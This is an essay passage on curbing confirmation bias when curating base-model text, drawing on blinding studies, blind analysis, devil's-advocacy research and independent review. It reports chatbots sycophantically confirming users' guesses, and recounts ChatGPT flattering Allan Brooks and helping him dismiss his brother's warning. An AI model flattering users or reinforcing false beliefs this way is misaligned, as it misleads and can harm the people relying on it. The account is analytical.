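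The two studies conflict less than their averages suggest, because an average exaggeration of between 4% and 14% would lie inside both intervals. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled studies of each kind and got ratios of 0.86 for comparisons within trials and 0.82 for comparisons between trials. They say that within-trial studies found larger effects, but these figures don't show that. They have moderate confidence in the first figure and low confidence in the second, mainly because few between-trial studies adjusted for other differences.

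The evidence therefore best supports a modest bias on average, with a lot of variation between judges. The within-trial comparison is closer to a curator's situation because it measures what happens when a person with particular knowledge judges particular material.

A curator is probably more prone to bias than the average trial doctor. According to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour, bias is more likely when what observers are measuring is not clearly defined, is hard to perceive, or requires subjective assessment, and when they have an interest in the result. At least three of these conditions apply when a curator chooses the continuation that "seems right".

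Few researchers outside medicine use blind methods. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, searched the text of published papers by computer and reviewed the literature. They found that blind methods were uncommon, and that studies without them tended to report larger effects and more significant results. This is again a comparison between studies, which may also differ in ways other than blinding.

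### Whether an outsider adds anything

These comparisons don't separate the effect of knowing the treatment from the effect of having a stake in the result, because the unblinded judges often both knew the treatment and worked on the trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored each unblinded judge's involvement in the trial as a rough measure of how much the judge wanted the treatment to succeed. The score didn't predict the size of the bias, but with only 21 trials they could easily have missed a connection.

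Some trials provide a better test by sending their data to an outside committee. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual procedure. Doctors at each hospital decide whether a patient has had another stroke, then send brain scans, records or video to a central team of experts, who decide again. The trial normally uses the experts' decision.

An adjudication committee seems to change little when the hospital doctors are already blind to the treatment. In a trial of clopidogrel with 4,881 patients, estimates of the drug's effect did not differ substantially between the doctors' decisions and the committee's. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, which reports this result, suggests that a committee may be unnecessary when a trial hides the treatment well and trains its doctors. *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative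 data alone* reports that a review of 47 trials also found no difference between committees and local judges.

Evidence from open-label trials, in which everyone knows the treatment, is mixed. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local doctors, compared with central reviewers, slightly overestimated how long drugs held back a cancer but not how many tumours shrank. One of the studies that Pitre and colleagues pooled did find an overestimate for tumour response in early-phase trials. Central reviewers in cancer trials are often blind as well as independent, so even a clear difference wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

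Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal bias either, unless the disagreements all point the same way. In a European stroke trial, local and central judges gave different disability scores to 25.8% of patients, but *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports that both sets of scores led to similar estimates for each of the three treatments tested. These judges agreed slightly less often than those in the 21 trials above, but their disagreements mostly cancelled out.

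The criteria a judge applies can matter as much as who the judge is. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* describes PARAGON-HF, a trial whose committee counted a hospital stay as heart failure only if the records met strict criteria. The result was borderline with the committee's verdicts, but nominally positive with the local doctors' verdicts and also when experts rejudged the same cases by looser criteria.

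This suggests that hiding the hypothesis from whoever selects the text helps a curator more than finding a neutral person and telling them the hypothesis. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied knowledge of the hypothesis separately from a stake in the result. In practice, she will usually still need another person to do the selecting, because she already knows her own hypothesis.

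### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Physicists have a similar problem when they measure a quantity that already has an expected value. Analysts look for mistakes when a result looks wrong and may stop once it looks right. The published value can then drift towards the expected one, even if every correction was legitimate. janus's habit of sampling until a continuation is good enough has the same structure.

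Klein and Roodman's 2005 review of blind analysis in nuclear and particle physics describes several ways to keep researchers from biasing results toward what they expect. In one, the software adds a secret number, called a hidden offset, to every result it displays.

Suppose a team is measuring a particle's lifetime, which earlier experiments put at 2.20 microseconds, and the secret number is 0.37. The analysis gives 2.14, so the screen shows 2.51. The team corrects a calibration error, and the screen changes to 2.56. They can see that the correction raised the result by 0.05, but not whether it brought the result closer to 2.20. They keep looking for errors until they agree that the analysis is finished. Only then do they subtract the secret number and publish the result, 2.19, as they would have published any other.

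Robert MacCoun, a psychologist, and Saul Perlmutter, a physicist, argued in *Nature* in 2015 that more sciences should adopt blind analysis. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) describes the version used in psychology. Someone alters the data to hide the effect of interest, which could tempt the analysts, but preserves everything else so they can still look for outliers and check data quality.

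Researchers can't blind a paragraph by shifting a number, but they can hide its source from the person classifying it. If a researcher is deciding whether each story blames lost records, a colleague can shuffle the stories from two prompts together and not tell her which prompt produced each one. When she reaches the story about the missing diary, she won't know which prompt's total her decision could raise.

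### Blinding compared with preregistration

Blinding has an advantage over preregistering an analysis plan, because researchers can look at most of the data before settling their method. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, by Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers, tests whether this helps. 120 teams answered the same two questions about religion and well-being from the same dataset. Some teams preregistered their analysis, while the others developed theirs on an altered version of the data and then ran it on the real data.

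The teams that worked on altered data departed from their plans less often, and on fewer points when they did. This may be because a team that has seen the shape of its data can foresee problems that would otherwise force it to change its plan. The experimenters had also expected these teams to save time, but both methods took about as long.

The experiment measured how well teams kept to their plans, not whether their conclusions were right. The project also left little room for bias on its first question, whether religious people report greater well-being. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues report that all but three teams found a clearly positive relation. The second question, whether that relation depends on how normal it is to be religious in a given country, left more room for bias, as 65% of teams found a clear effect.

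Curators may benefit from the same flexibility, because it is hard to write a good rule for selecting a model's continuations of an opening without having seen any. A curator could write the rule using continuations of a different opening, or using the real ones with the relevant parts blanked out.

### A procedure for curated text

The following procedure combines both remedies.

1. The curator writes two openings of similar length and tone. In one, a historian asks what became of a failed firm's files. In the other, the historian has the firm's complete and orderly archive and wants to know why the firm failed anyway.
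2. A program samples 20 continuations from each opening and removes the openings. It numbers the 40 passages at random, shuffles them, and saves the list of sources in a file that nobody opens yet.
3. Before anyone reads the passages, the curator writes a criterion that doesn't mention her theory. It might be to keep the ten passages that explain most specifically how one event led to the next.
4. A colleague who doesn't know the theory applies the criterion alone and records his ten choices where he can't change them.
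5. They open the file and report how many of the ten came from each opening, together with all 40 passages.

If the source of a passage has nothing to do with the colleague's choices, about five of the ten will come from each opening. There is only about a 3% chance that eight or more would come from the opening that favours the theory. That result would mean that this opening produced passages that met the criterion better, or that the colleague liked them better for some other reason. The curator gains ten passages to think about that nobody chose for agreeing with her.

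She can also copy the design of the within-trial studies by making her own ten choices from the same pool, with the sources visible, before she sees her colleague's. Suppose nine of hers come from the favourable opening and five of his do. Dividing those twenty choices equally between them at random would give her nine or more of the favourable ones about 7% of the time. One session is therefore too small to establish that she is biased, but the same gap over several sessions would be hard to attribute to chance.

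The procedure suits the first round better than later ones. Once the colleague has kept a passage and the model has continued from it, he has to read the earlier text before he can judge the continuation, and by the third or fourth paragraph he will have a good idea of what the story is about. He will also get tired, because ten rounds of four continuations come to 40 paragraphs for a single branch, and 400 if he follows all ten of his choices.

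Blind selection matters most in the first round. Suppose that knowing the theory raises the odds of picking a supporting continuation by a factor of about 1.56, the average distortion in the 21 trials. At a branch point where one continuation in four supports the theory, the chance of keeping a supporting one rises from 25% to 34%. That change is small for a doctor judging one patient, but in the earlier example, keeping a supporting continuation in the first round raised the chance of further support from 0.3 to 0.9, so a small bias there can determine what the rest of the tree is about. A curator who has a colleague's help for only half an hour should use it on the first branch points.

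### Guessing where a passage came from

Judges can still infer which opening a passage came from after the openings are removed. A passage in which the historian finds an empty filing room, for example, almost certainly came from the first opening. Studies of how pollutants affect animals have a similar problem when the observer can perceive the treatment. *EthoCRED*, a framework for judging such studies, recognizes that blinding may be impossible in these cases and doesn't count a study as unreliable for that reason alone.

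The curator can hide some of the traces. Before members of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' team rated how subjective each trial's outcome was, others blanked out every table, graph and passage that compared blinded with unblinded judges, and no rater saw the results by accident. A curator's assistant could similarly replace each cause of the firm's collapse with "the cause", and the selector could judge how well the rest of the passage explains what followed. This works for a passage that mentions lost records once, but if the whole passage is about them, the assistant would have to remove so much that the selector couldn't judge what was left.

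It is better to test the blinding than to assume it worked. After the colleague has recorded his choices, the curator shows him both openings and asks him to guess the source of every passage, including those he rejected. If she asked earlier, he might start looking for clues. If he guessed at random, he would get about 20 of the 40 right, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time. A score of 27 or more would therefore show that he could recognise the sources. A lower score is weaker evidence that he couldn't, because a selector who recognises the source 60% of the time will still score below 27 in about four sessions out of five.

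A selector who guesses well may still have chosen fairly, and his wrong guesses help show whether he did. If he mistook six passages from the second opening for passages from the first and kept most of them, he seems to favour passages he associates with the first opening, whatever their actual source. If instead he kept passages from the first opening as often when he misjudged their source as when he guessed it correctly, those passages may simply have been better. With 40 passages, each group will be small, so the curator would need to combine several sessions. The guesses are also not fully independent of the choices, since the selector may assume that the passages he liked came from the opening he likes.

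### Selectors who already agree

Hiding the theory from a selector doesn't help if he would have come up with it himself. Colleagues tend to have read the same books and worked in the same places. For example, a colleague who has spent years cleaning up after undocumented software would already believe that organisations fail when they stop writing things down.

Suppose a selector chooses one of four continuations, and only one supports the curator's theory. If he is twice as likely to pick that one as any given other, he will keep it 40% of the time, while a neutral selector would keep it 25% of the time. The curator could ask for a second selector who is likely to disagree with her theory, perhaps an accountant who thinks that firms fail because they run out of money, and report the two sets of choices separately. If both selectors keep the same passages, a shared preference for her theory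 is a less likely explanation.

People often find an argument better when they accept its conclusion, which also makes quality hard to separate from agreement. A criterion such as "the most insightful passage" makes it easy for the selector to reward agreement, perhaps without noticing. "The passage with the most claims that someone could look up" is easier to apply impartially, although it will sometimes favour a dull passage over a good idea. A strict criterion can also change the result, as in PARAGON-HF. The curator should therefore publish the criterion beside the selection, and ideally have the selector apply two criteria.

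### A language model as the selector

A language model could judge the passages instead of a person. A fresh copy has no memory of the session and no career that depends on the theory. It receives only the passages and the criterion, and it doesn't tire after 40 paragraphs. It can also judge the same pool many times in different orders, which matters because model judges can favour a passage for its position in the list.

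But model judges can be biased too. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models could often distinguish their own summaries from those written by people or other models. When further training made a model better at recognising its own text, its preference for that text also grew. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation. They found that models gave higher ratings than humans did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that was predictable to the judging model, whether or not that model had written it.

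All 40 passages in the procedure come from one base model, so a judge that favours that model's writing will favour all of them about equally. The preference becomes a problem if the pool also contains passages from a second model or passages that the curator wrote or edited.

A judge's preference for predictable text is a more serious problem. If people have often written stories about lost archives, a judge may prefer such stories because they are familiar, and the curator would mistake this for impartial support for her theory. The problem gets worse in later rounds if the judge sees the preceding text. Once that text gives lost records as the cause, a continuation that gives the same cause is more predictable. The judge's preference then adds to the bias already created by the context, which is the feedback the curator wanted to interrupt. She can reduce this effect by showing the judge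 each passage without the preceding text, though some passages will then make no sense.

A curator who uses a model as the judge can also easily redo a selection she dislikes by rewording the criterion or switching to another model. She should therefore commit to the judge, the criterion and the number of runs before she starts.

The checks for a human judge also apply to a model. The researcher can ask it to guess which opening each passage came from, and compare its choices with a blind colleague's on one pool of 40 passages. If the model keeps many more passages from the favourable opening than the colleague does, she shouldn't let it choose for the other nine rounds. Even if the two agree, they may share a bias, since the model learned from text that people like her colleague wrote.

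## Sampling disconfirming framings: randomised experiments

Even a neutral selector can keep only what the model has produced. If the opening sentence hints at missing files, nearly every continuation may blame lost records, and it won't matter much who chooses among them. A disconfirming framing adds other continuations to the pool. The researcher might begin with a historian who finds the firm's archive intact, or with a hostile review of a book that argues for her theory. She can't simply ask a base model for objections, as she could ask a chatbot, so she has to start a document that objections would naturally follow.

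The safeguard relies on the idea that people judge better when they consider how they might be wrong. Psychologists have tested this idea in randomised experiments since the 1980s. The experiments below used students, online volunteers and models trained to follow instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about curators of base models.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of reducing bias. In one experiment, people assessed new evidence about a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were led to consider the opposite, for example by asking whether they would have thought as highly of a study if its results had pointed the other way. They were prompted to do this either by an instruction or by materials that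 made the opposite possibility easier to notice.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. This is plausible, because most people already think they are being fair and the instruction doesn't specify what to do differently. A curator who resolves to choose impartially has the same problem. But the two experiments had only about 150 participants in total, according to a library abstract of Lord and colleagues' paper, so each condition was fairly small.

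The technique has also reduced anchoring, which Vaccaro looked for in language models. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against a suggested value, which weakened the value's influence on their estimates.

Listing alternatives can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. They gave 79 students a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning, on average. Those who had learned that this side won said they would have given it 58%. The average was 54% among students who learned the result and listed two ways the war could have gone differently,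 and 68% among those who had to list ten.

The students who had to list ten thoughts averaged just under nine and found it hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other ways the war could have gone. An earlier experiment with 56 students gave a similar result. The evidence that listing ten thoughts does harm is stronger than the evidence that listing two helps, because the two-thought group did not differ significantly from students who knew the result and listed nothing.

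Follow-up work supports this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people who listed 12 ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently again showed more bias, unless they blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* also reports the backfire effect. But Sanna and Schwarz worked on all three papers, and the groups in the war experiments had only about 20 people each, so an independent replication would be worth more than another study of the same kind.

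A model can write ten objections in a few seconds, so a curator doesn't have to think of them herself. This may protect her from the backfire effect. But the effect could still occur if she samples sixty continuations from an opposing prompt and finds only one good objection. She might conclude that her theory has few weaknesses, when the model was just bad at finding them.

### Five kinds of feedback

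Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis of sycophantic chatbots on 557 people, using a puzzle based on one by the psychologist Peter Wason. In Wason's 1960 version, people saw the numbers 2-4-6, learned that they fitted a hidden rule, and proposed other triples to work out the rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People who guessed "increasing even numbers" tended to test triples like 8-10-12, which fitted their guess. Each "yes" seemed to confirm the guess, although it was too narrow. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

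In the new version, a chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, supplied the triples, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants were assigned to one of five versions of the chatbot. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. They then did the same for two more triples. The table shows the average change in confidence from the first guess to the last for four of the chatbot versions.

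| How the chatbot chose its triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it liked, with no instruction about triples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the first three versions, all the triples obeyed the rule. In the fifth, the chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

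The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became more confident on average, although about 94% of them finished with a wrong answer. Among people who never found the rule, contradicting triples lowered confidence by 15.8 points, while confirming ones raised it by 10.5 points.

The evidence that contradiction helped people find the right answer is weaker. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143), and the difference between 14.1% and 5.9% was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043). A curator who samples disconfirming framings should therefore expect to become less sure of her theory, but not necessarily to find a better one.

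Becoming less sure was the right response in this experiment because most participants had guessed wrong. The experiment can't show how opposition affects someone who is right. The triples had to obey the rule, so a participant who correctly guessed "all even numbers" could not receive one that contradicted the guess. A base model, however, will write a fluent case against a true theory as readily as against a false one, and the curator may lose confidence in both.

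Other reasons for caution are that the task was abstract, nothing depended on the answer, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. A researcher who has worked on a theory for years may be harder to persuade, and a base model might be less agreeable than this chatbot.

Dropout also differed between the groups, with 16.1% of people in the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who felt lost may have been more likely to leave, which would make the random triples look more helpful than they were. But even if everyone who left the random group would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule. Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude incomplete cases, but they used partial answers instead to reduce this problem and disclosed the change.

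### Why random examples did better than opposed ones

Batista and Griffiths do not report a direct test of random triples against contradicting ones. With about 100 people in each group, a gap as large as the one between 29.5% and 14.1% would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments, so it is probably real.

One likely reason is that a contradicting example is chosen to contradict only the guess a person has stated. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by 2", the chatbot might reply with 2-8-14, which rules that guess out but still fits "numbers that go up by equal steps" and "increasing even numbers". The person can switch to one of those and still be wrong. A random triple is chosen without regard to any particular guess, so it can rule out several at once. Three different even numbers in random order are increasing only one time in six, so about 97% of the time, at least one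 of two such triples will refute every guess that requires increasing numbers.

The researcher could make the same mistake with her opposing prompts. If she writes one in which the firm kept excellent records, the firm may fail in the continuations because staff never read them. She might then revise her theory to "organisations fail when they stop reading what they have written down" and feel that it has survived a serious challenge. A prompt about a price war or a dishonest treasurer would challenge both versions of the theory.

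The random triples came from the true rule, which is another advantage she can't reproduce with a language model. A continuation sampled from a neutral prompt comes from the model's prediction of how such a text would continue. To get the equivalent of the random group, she would have to study real firms picked at random.

Wason's puzzle is also designed to favour disconfirmation, because the true rule is broader than most people's guesses. As Jhaveri and colleagues note, later work showed that a confirming test can refute a guess when the true rule is narrower than the guess. If lost records ruin only firms with complicated machinery, the researcher could discover this by checking which of the firms that lost their records survived. She would learn much less from firms with perfect archives.

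### Narrow and broad searches

People steer search engines much as curators steer models. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People who already thought caffeine was healthy tended to choose search terms that favoured that view, and similar patterns appeared for nuclear energy, crime and other subjects. In the studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had been trying to confirm a belief.

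Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random to measure the effect of the term itself. For example, some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, in the direction of the assigned term. When people were given different caffeine terms but secretly shown the same results, their beliefs did not differ, so the effect came from the search results rather than the wording of the terms.

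Several of the studies tested possible remedies. In one with 130 people, those who made a second search of their own held on to their earlier beliefs as strongly as those who made only one. Another asked people, before they searched, to imagine how their beliefs might differ if they had used the opposite term. This roughly halved the gap between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

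Changing the results had a more dependable effect. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability, and without their knowledge it gave either a narrow answer or one covering several viewpoints. The broad answers moved the average belief by 0.58 points, and people rated them just as useful as the narrow ones. These studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Even so, they suggest that a curator should sample an opposing prompt and read the output, since imagining the opposite leaves much of the bias in place. They also suggest that a second prompt she chooses herself may not help much if it comes from the same beliefs as the first.

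However, the experiment in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that online searching reduced belief in misinformation on average, whatever goal the researchers gave people. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to look for support for it. One explanation is that even a biased search can turn up web pages written by people who disagree. A base model's text depends more closely on its prompt, so a curator who looks only for support is less likely to come across a correction by accident.

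### Asking a model to look for counterexamples

Language models have a similar bias when they try to solve Wason's puzzle themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a triple and 45 turns to guess the hidden rule and test new triples. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and models that did so less often tended to find the rule more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods that had helped people. In one, they told the model to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In the other, they had it look for two rules at once, one for triples that fitted and one for those that didn't, so that a failed test became an example of the second rule. They report that such prompts raised the average rate of discovery from 42% to 56%.

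The detailed results show that these averages describe only the six models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The other five found the rule 19% of the time without help. The first method raised this to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. Base models are probably more like these five, and even less able to follow either instruction, because the five had training as assistants. There is little reason to expect a base model to look for counterexamples unless the text it is continuing already includes such a search.

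More importantly, the puzzle program gives correct feedback after every test. When a model proposes a triple that contradicts its guess, the program reports whether the triple obeys the rule. The researcher gets no such feedback when she samples a story in which a firm with perfect records collapses. The story gives her something to check, but she can't learn from the model whether such firms exist.

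### Role-played and sincere opposition

Using an opposing framing is a kind of devil's advocacy, which means arguing against a position on request. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, has compared this with sincere dissent. She describes an early experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Participants who all favoured low compensation in an injury case discussed it by computer, in what they took to be groups of four, and had to agree on a sum. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate. Both conditions used the same scripted arguments.

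After facing sincere dissent, people listed thoughts on both sides of the case, whereas those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position. The role-play seemed to give them practice in defending it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that people suggested more and better solutions to a management problem after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing a devil's advocate assigned by the experimenter. This was true whether the advocate's own views were unknown, known to agree with the group, or known to match the assigned argument. Doubt that the speaker believes the argument may therefore not fully explain why devil's advocates have less effect.

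These experiments counted thoughts and solutions but did not test whether people made better decisions. The sincere dissenter was also following a script, so the effect depended on whether people thought the opposition was spontaneous. A curator can't think this about her own opposing prompt because she knows she asked for the objections, and she may read them mainly as practice in answering them.

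Studies that compare devil's advocacy with no opposition are more encouraging. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research as showing that groups do better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice and no organised conflict. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also favoured devil's advocacy over unopposed expert advice. This doesn't contradict Nemeth's results, because role-played opposition can be better than none and still be worse than sincere opposition.

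Researchers have also begun to use language models as devil's advocates. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a model played this role in group discussions between junior and senior members. One junior member felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another participant questioned whether it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

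*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found a clearer benefit in a randomised experiment with 138 groups of three. Each member had some private information about job candidates, and a group could identify the best one only by sharing it. The groups agreed on the right candidate 32.6% of the time without help and 56.5% of the time with a model that didn't know the answer. The model played devil's advocate, but it also summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak. The summaries and encouragement could explain the whole gain because they help bring out private information, but a curator working alone has no colleagues with information to share.

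She could make the opposing prompts more sincere by asking the accountant who believes that firms fail because they run out of money to write them. He would probably raise difficulties that she wouldn't think of, and she would find it harder to dismiss them as an exercise.

### Keeping the weak objections

People in the experiments with contradicting triples and scripted dissenters couldn't choose which objections they received, but a curator can keep the opposing continuations that are easiest to answer.

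Suppose one in five continuations from an opposing prompt contains a serious objection to a researcher's theory. If she samples one continuation, she has a 20% chance of getting a serious objection. If she samples four and keeps a serious objection whenever there is one, the chance rises to 59%. If she instead keeps a weak objection whenever she can, the chance falls to 0.16%, because all four would have to be serious. Her record would include an opposing branch in every case, and she could truthfully say that she had looked for evidence against her theory.

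She may do this without meaning to. A strong objection to a theory she believes may seem confused or irrelevant to her, while a weak one is easy to follow and seems well written. Once she keeps the weak one, the model is likely to continue with more weak arguments from the same critic. The critic may even be won over by the end of the page, as sceptics in stories often are. She could finish the session more confident than if she had never sampled any opposition.

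A model can also produce weak objections that she did nothing to encourage. If the opposing prompt describes the critic as a bitter rival, the text may be abusive and contain few arguments. The framing should make good objections likely, for instance by presenting the text as a careful review by someone who has read hundreds of bankruptcy files.

### Three sets of prompts

The simplest way to prevent this is to sample equal numbers of continuations from supporting, neutral and opposing prompts and keep all of them. The prompts should have the same style and similar length, so that they differ mainly in what they suggest about the cause.

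| Set | Example of an opening | Who writes the set |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | "The firm closed after forty years, and by then nobody could find its manuals. This chapter describes its last two." | The researcher |
| Neutral | "The firm closed after forty years. This chapter describes its last two." | A colleague who doesn't know the theory |
| Opposing | "The firm closed after forty years, with its manuals complete to the last page. This chapter describes its last two." | A colleague who disagrees with the theory |

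Each set should contain several openings, because any single wording may have a peculiar effect. With four openings per set and ten continuations from each, she would have 40 passages per set and 120 in all, which would take about an hour and a quarter to read at 150 words each. The opposing openings should also differ in substance. One could describe complete manuals, and the others could suggest a price war, fraud, or the loss of a major customer. Otherwise she may oppose only the exact version of the theory she began with, as the chatbot did when it answered "up by 2" with 2-8-14.

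The program extends every passage to the same length without offering the researcher a choice. Before she starts, she fixes the number of passages and the rule for counting support. She then reads the passages in shuffled order with their openings hidden.

Suppose 34 of the 40 supporting passages blame lost records, compared with 12 of the neutral ones and 3 of the opposing ones. The supporting prompts then account for most of the agreement she would have seen in an ordinary session. Her best estimate of how often the model gives this explanation without a hint is 12 in 40, or 30%, but with so few passages the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 45%.

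If the counts were 36, 30 and 22 instead, the model would seem to have a real tendency to give lost records as the cause, since it does so more than half the time even when the opening points away from that explanation. She should look at the opposing openings separately before concluding this. An opening that says the manuals were complete almost rules out lost records, so a low count would be expected there. The count is more informative for an opening that mentions a price war, which does not rule them out.

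She shouldn't add the three sets together, because the total depends on her decision to use equal numbers. In the first example the total is 49 out of 120, or 41%, but it would have been 52% if she had sampled twice as many supporting passages. Using equal numbers ensures that she reads as much opposition as support, but it doesn't imply that the two sides are equally likely to be right.

The counts measure the model's output, so the content of the passages matters more for a theory about organisations. After counting, she can list every checkable objection in the opposing set. One might be that firms in regulated industries keep excellent records and fail just as often. That may be false, but she could settle it with bankruptcy data she might not have thought to look at.

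If the researcher wants to quote a few passages, she should apply the same amount of selection to both sides. She picks the best supporting passage out of 40, and a colleague who disagrees with her picks the best opposing passage out of 40, which is about 5.3 bits of selection each. Letting him choose prevents her from presenting a weak objection as the strongest the model could produce.

She should also write down how confident she is in her theory before and after reading. Her confidence will probably drop, judging by the evidence from Batista and Griffiths. The drop alone doesn't show that she was wrong, because the opposing prompts would have produced objections to a true theory too. She should name the objection that changed her mind and check whether it is correct.

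## Handing the idea to an outside reader: case reports and studies of independent review

When the researcher reads forty passages written against her theory, she still reads them as someone who holds it and remembers the session. An outside reader didn't see the lost records recur in eloquent prose, so he can't be swayed by that, and he can compare the idea with what he already knows about organisations. But he collects no new data. If nobody has studied whether firms fail for lack of records, even five sensible colleagues can tell her only how plausible the idea sounds.

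The most vivid evidence for this safeguard comes from people who, while talking with chatbots, went much further astray than a curator is likely to.

### Five opinions on one theory

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from a town near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Within three weeks he believed he had invented a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. The New York Times reported his story that August, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives a longer account. Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and he sought outside opinions almost from the first day.

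| Whom he asked | What they had to go on | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Four old friends | Screenshots of the conversation | Enthusiasm, which encouraged him |
| Officials and cryptographers | Messages, and documents that ChatGPT had prepared | Silence, except for one cryptographer who sent him puzzles to crack and then stopped replying |
| Google's chatbot Gemini | The theory, put to it in leading questions | A reply that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable |
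| His older brother | A visit to his home | A warning to snap out of it, which ChatGPT helped him explain away |
| Gemini again, in a new chat | A neutral hypothetical question about the odds | An estimate that the chance of such a discovery was "approaching 0%" |

The last answer ended the episode, but only after Brooks had carried messages between the two chatbots for half an hour and ChatGPT had conceded that none of it was real.

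Gemini's first reply was worthless as evidence because it was conditional. Anyone who could break all encryption would be a genius, whether or not Brooks could. For the second reply, Brooks had asked how likely someone in his position was to be wrong. The answer depended mostly on how rarely such claims turn out to be right, and Gemini gave it without finding an error in the mathematics. If one such claim in ten thousand is correct, even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 leaves only about a 1% chance that the claim is right. Brooks had spent three weeks adding up apparent evidence and had lost sight of the odds he should have started from. An outside reader can supply those odds without knowing the details.

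Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that Brooks's certainty also began to weaken when none of the experts answered. He was right to take this seriously, although any single silence meant little. Suppose an expert replies to 5% of strangers whose discovery is real and to 2% of those whose discovery isn't. One silence is then 0.97 times as likely if the discovery is real as if it isn't, but fifty silences are only about 0.21 times as likely. Brooks had written to dozens of people by the time he put the neutral question to Gemini, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the question and how much to doubts he already had.

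The friends, who saw ChatGPT's text, were taken in and liked the theory, but the brother was alarmed when he saw Brooks himself.

### Who lives to tell the story

In a similar case, Joe Alary, also from the Toronto area, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an artificial companion that he believed was leading him to a unified theory of physics. He then hired programmers to build an interface for it. According to Milton, they opened his files and found only fragments of meaningless code that he had saved over the previous day's. A therapist and a stay in a psychiatric ward had not persuaded him that he was wrong. The programmers tested his work harder than an admirer would, because they had to use it.

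A man whom Michigan Public calls James spent $900 on a computer to rescue a chatbot that he thought was alive. He came to his senses a few paragraphs into the newspaper's article about Brooks. He saw what was wrong in a stranger's story and recognised the story as his own, though nobody had judged his idea.

These stories are weak evidence about how often outside advice works, because we hear them from people who recovered. People who dismissed the advice and still believe their delusion don't give interviews about it. Michigan Public does mention relatives of such people, including a man who has given up hope of reconnecting with his wife, who believed she was reaching spirits through ChatGPT. Paech, Klyman and colleagues (2026) describe the public reports of harm as anecdotal and say it remains unclear how users and chatbots interact over a long delusional spiral.

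All of these people were also using assistants, which developers train to please. Milton reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran the company's own tools on more than 200 messages from the Brooks conversation. The tools classified 86% as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special Brooks was. A base model has no such training, but a curator who keeps what seems right can produce a similar effect through her own choices. That effect comes from prose that agrees with her rather than from praise, and an outside reader probably has less influence to undo.

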